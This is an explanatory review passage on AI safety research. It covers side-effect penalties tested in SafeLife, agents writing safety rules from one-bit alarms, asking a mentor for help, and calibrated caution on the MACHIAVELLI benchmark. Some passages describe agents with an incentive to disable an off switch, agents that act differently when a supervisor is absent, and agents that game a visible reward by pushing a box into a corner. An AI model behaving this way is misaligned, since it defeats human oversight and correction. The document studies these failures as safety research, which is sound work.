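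Suppose one auxiliary goal rewards the delivery robot for being near intact flowers. The robot could earn 10 from this goal after doing nothing or taking the long route, but only 4 after driving through the garden. The penalty for the garden route is therefore 6λ, which outweighs the route's advantage of 1.5 if λ is above 0.25. The designer doesn't have to list garden damage as a harm, but the penalty appears only because one of the goals depends on flowers.

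Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The researchers separately measured damage to green patterns, which does not affect the reward. They used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated by compressing images of the game into a single number. The table compares the method with PPO, the same training algorithm without the penalty.

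| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

One goal worked surprisingly well, even though nobody had chosen it to protect green cells. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. Using four or eight goals gave unexpectedly poor results, although more goals had helped in earlier gridworld tests. The researchers evaluated each agent on the levels it had trained on, so the table does not show how well the caution carries over to new levels.

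The weight λ matters as much here as it does for an ordinary penalty. Agents trained with a final λ of 0.1 did well, those with 0.5 were more cautious, and those with higher values stopped moving. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recommends starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

### Compared with what?

Both penalties measure change from a baseline, and each common baseline can lead to bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems below in gridworlds and described the third in a thought experiment.

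| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | An agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it, because eating is irreversible |
| The state if the agent had never acted | An agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the belt, then puts it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee incurs no penalty |

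SafeLife provides a larger example of the first problem. Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. This penalty protected green cells well when the rest of the level was still, but when new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

The third baseline performed best in the gridworlds. Turner's thesis compared several versions of attainable utility preservation on five tasks, and only one achieved the best outcome on all of them. That version used the third baseline, looked several steps ahead and penalised gains in ability as well as losses. Penalising gains matters when an agent can disable its off switch, because staying on increases what it can achieve later. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

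Neither method measures harm to people directly. A car that soaks a pedestrian can still go everywhere it could before, and a robot that reads a private letter may gain options. Relative reachability also weights all states equally, although people care far more about some than others. Turner and colleagues add that an agent's effects on distant places may not change its auxiliary values, and that their penalty does not prevent serious mistakes during training. The designer still has to supply the auxiliary goals (or a way to generate them), the penalty's weight, and a definition of doing nothing.

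### Safety rules written from one-bit warnings

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested whether a language-model agent can write its own safety rules when its only information about safety is an alarm. The alarm marks a step as dangerous but gives no reason or severity.

The agent attempts a task three times per round. The same language model then reads the attempts, their rewards and any warnings, and writes up to ten rules for the next round. Its weights never change, so everything it learns is in those rules, which a person can read and correct.

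Gallego tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on five tasks from the gridworld suite by Leike and colleagues, running three rounds per task with three random seeds. In one task, pushing a box into a corner gives a visible reward of 45 but a true score of 35, while taking a detour gives 43 for both. After one round, the rules correctly classed approaching the box from the north as dangerous and from the west as safe. With Claude, the median number of warnings was zero on all five tasks by the final round. Both models also stopped triggering warnings by the second round in five written scenarios, such as moving a database.

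The results were less consistent on the task where a supervisor punishes the agent for stepping on a tile, but only while the supervisor is present. In the paper's text, both models have a true score of 41, the best possible, but in its results table Claude has a median of 25, with a range from 17 to 41. This task also depends on an alarm that still works when the supervisor is away.

False warnings did limited damage on average. Gallego told the model that warnings might be unreliable and added false warnings to safe steps at random. When half of all safe steps had false warnings, the average true score fell by 15%. Two tasks were unaffected, but on the supervisor task the score fell from 41 to 17 when a fifth of safe steps had false warnings, which matches the score of an agent that simply crosses the tile. On a boat-racing task, a false-warning rate of 5% led the agent to go the wrong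 way, although it recovered at higher rates.

Gallego did not test an alarm that misses some dangers, but expects it to be worse than one that gives false warnings. The model can compare false warnings across attempts, but it has no evidence of a danger that never triggers a warning. A comparison agent gives some indication of what might happen, because its reports showed no safety warnings after any attempt, even the dangerous ones, much as if the alarm had missed everything. With Claude, this agent kept pushing the box into the corner, and its rules were against taking the safer detour.

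Gallego concludes more broadly that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The main evidence is the boat race, where the comparison agent's median true score with Claude was −10, while agents with fixed instructions scored 20. But the comparison agent's visible reward was also lower, at −5 compared with 10, so it had become worse at the task by both measures rather than gaining reward at the expense of safety.

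The alarm in these experiments came from the hidden performance function, so someone had already specified what was dangerous. ROSARL's self-estimated penalty also requires a signal that marks unsafe states. Gallego argues that recognising a dangerous action is easier than writing a rule against it, which is plausible in cases like a box stuck in a corner. But the agent usually has to trigger the alarm before it can learn from it, so the method is better suited to simulation than to real-world use.

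### Stopping or asking when uncertain

An agent that stopped or asked for help whenever it was unsure could avoid having to learn from accidents. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that software agents should do this because they may be unable to undo mistakes such as deleting a record or sending a message, whereas a chatbot can correct a false statement. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent makes ten unchecked assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

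Asking for help adds its own loss, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose the delivery robot has a 5% chance of crashing on an icy street, and a crash is a loss of 200. Its expected loss is 10. If a remote operator would reduce this to 2 and calling the operator adds 3, the robot should ask, because the total is only 5. If the robot's chance of crashing were 2% and the other numbers stayed the same, its expected loss would be 4 and it should drive on.

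With no operator available, the robot can only drive or stop. Stopping loses a delivery worth 8, so it should stop on the first street and drive on the second. This calculation includes only listed harms. The robot would therefore not ask or stop before driving through a garden unless it treated the missing penalty as unknown, as in inverse reward design.

A theoretical example shows why caution alone cannot replace help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice. A person who knows the answer can tell the agent which action to take in a single reply.

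In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one.

The rate of questions can safely fall towards zero if two further conditions hold. First, advice must carry over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, taking the mentor's action for one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant. Second, the mentor's way of choosing actions must be simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. The agent then asks mainly in unfamiliar situations, and its total risk approaches the mentor's.

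The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. Earlier proofs usually assumed that the agent could recover from every error, that it knew the safety rules in advance, or that the world had finitely many states. The new proof makes none of these assumptions, but learning may be extremely slow. Its bound on the total shortfall in reward grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many steps.

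Both proofs compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor drives over wet concrete, an agent that does the same has no shortfall.

An agent also needs a reason to accept help from someone who makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves that deferring to a person is always optimal if the person is perfectly rational and the agent is unsure what the person wants. If the person sometimes errs and the agent has no such uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. If the person sometimes errs and the agent is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty.

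### The price of caution

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious in a text-based adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically while pursuing goals. An agent that always chose the option with the fewest ethical violations earned an average reward of 35 over ten runs, about a third less than the 54 earned by an agent that pursued reward without restriction.

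Their method falls between these extremes. Five weaker models score each option, and the agent's penalty depends on how far those scores differ from the safest option's. The weight on the penalty rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Without restriction, the agent's measured violation rate was 21.5%. A target rate of 15% lowered it to 12.7% and barely reduced the agent's reward, which was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the reward fell to 39.5.

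The method needs feedback about violations after the agent has acted, so it cannot adjust the agent's caution after a disaster that the agent does not survive. It also needs a baseline action that never incurs a loss. Because it controls only the long-run average, Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

Stopping is a safe baseline for a parcel robot on a wide pavement, but it may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do on a level crossing. A software agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable. The designer therefore has to choose a fallback for each setting, such as clearing the tracks before stopping or restoring the old database, and the agent has to recognise which setting it is in.
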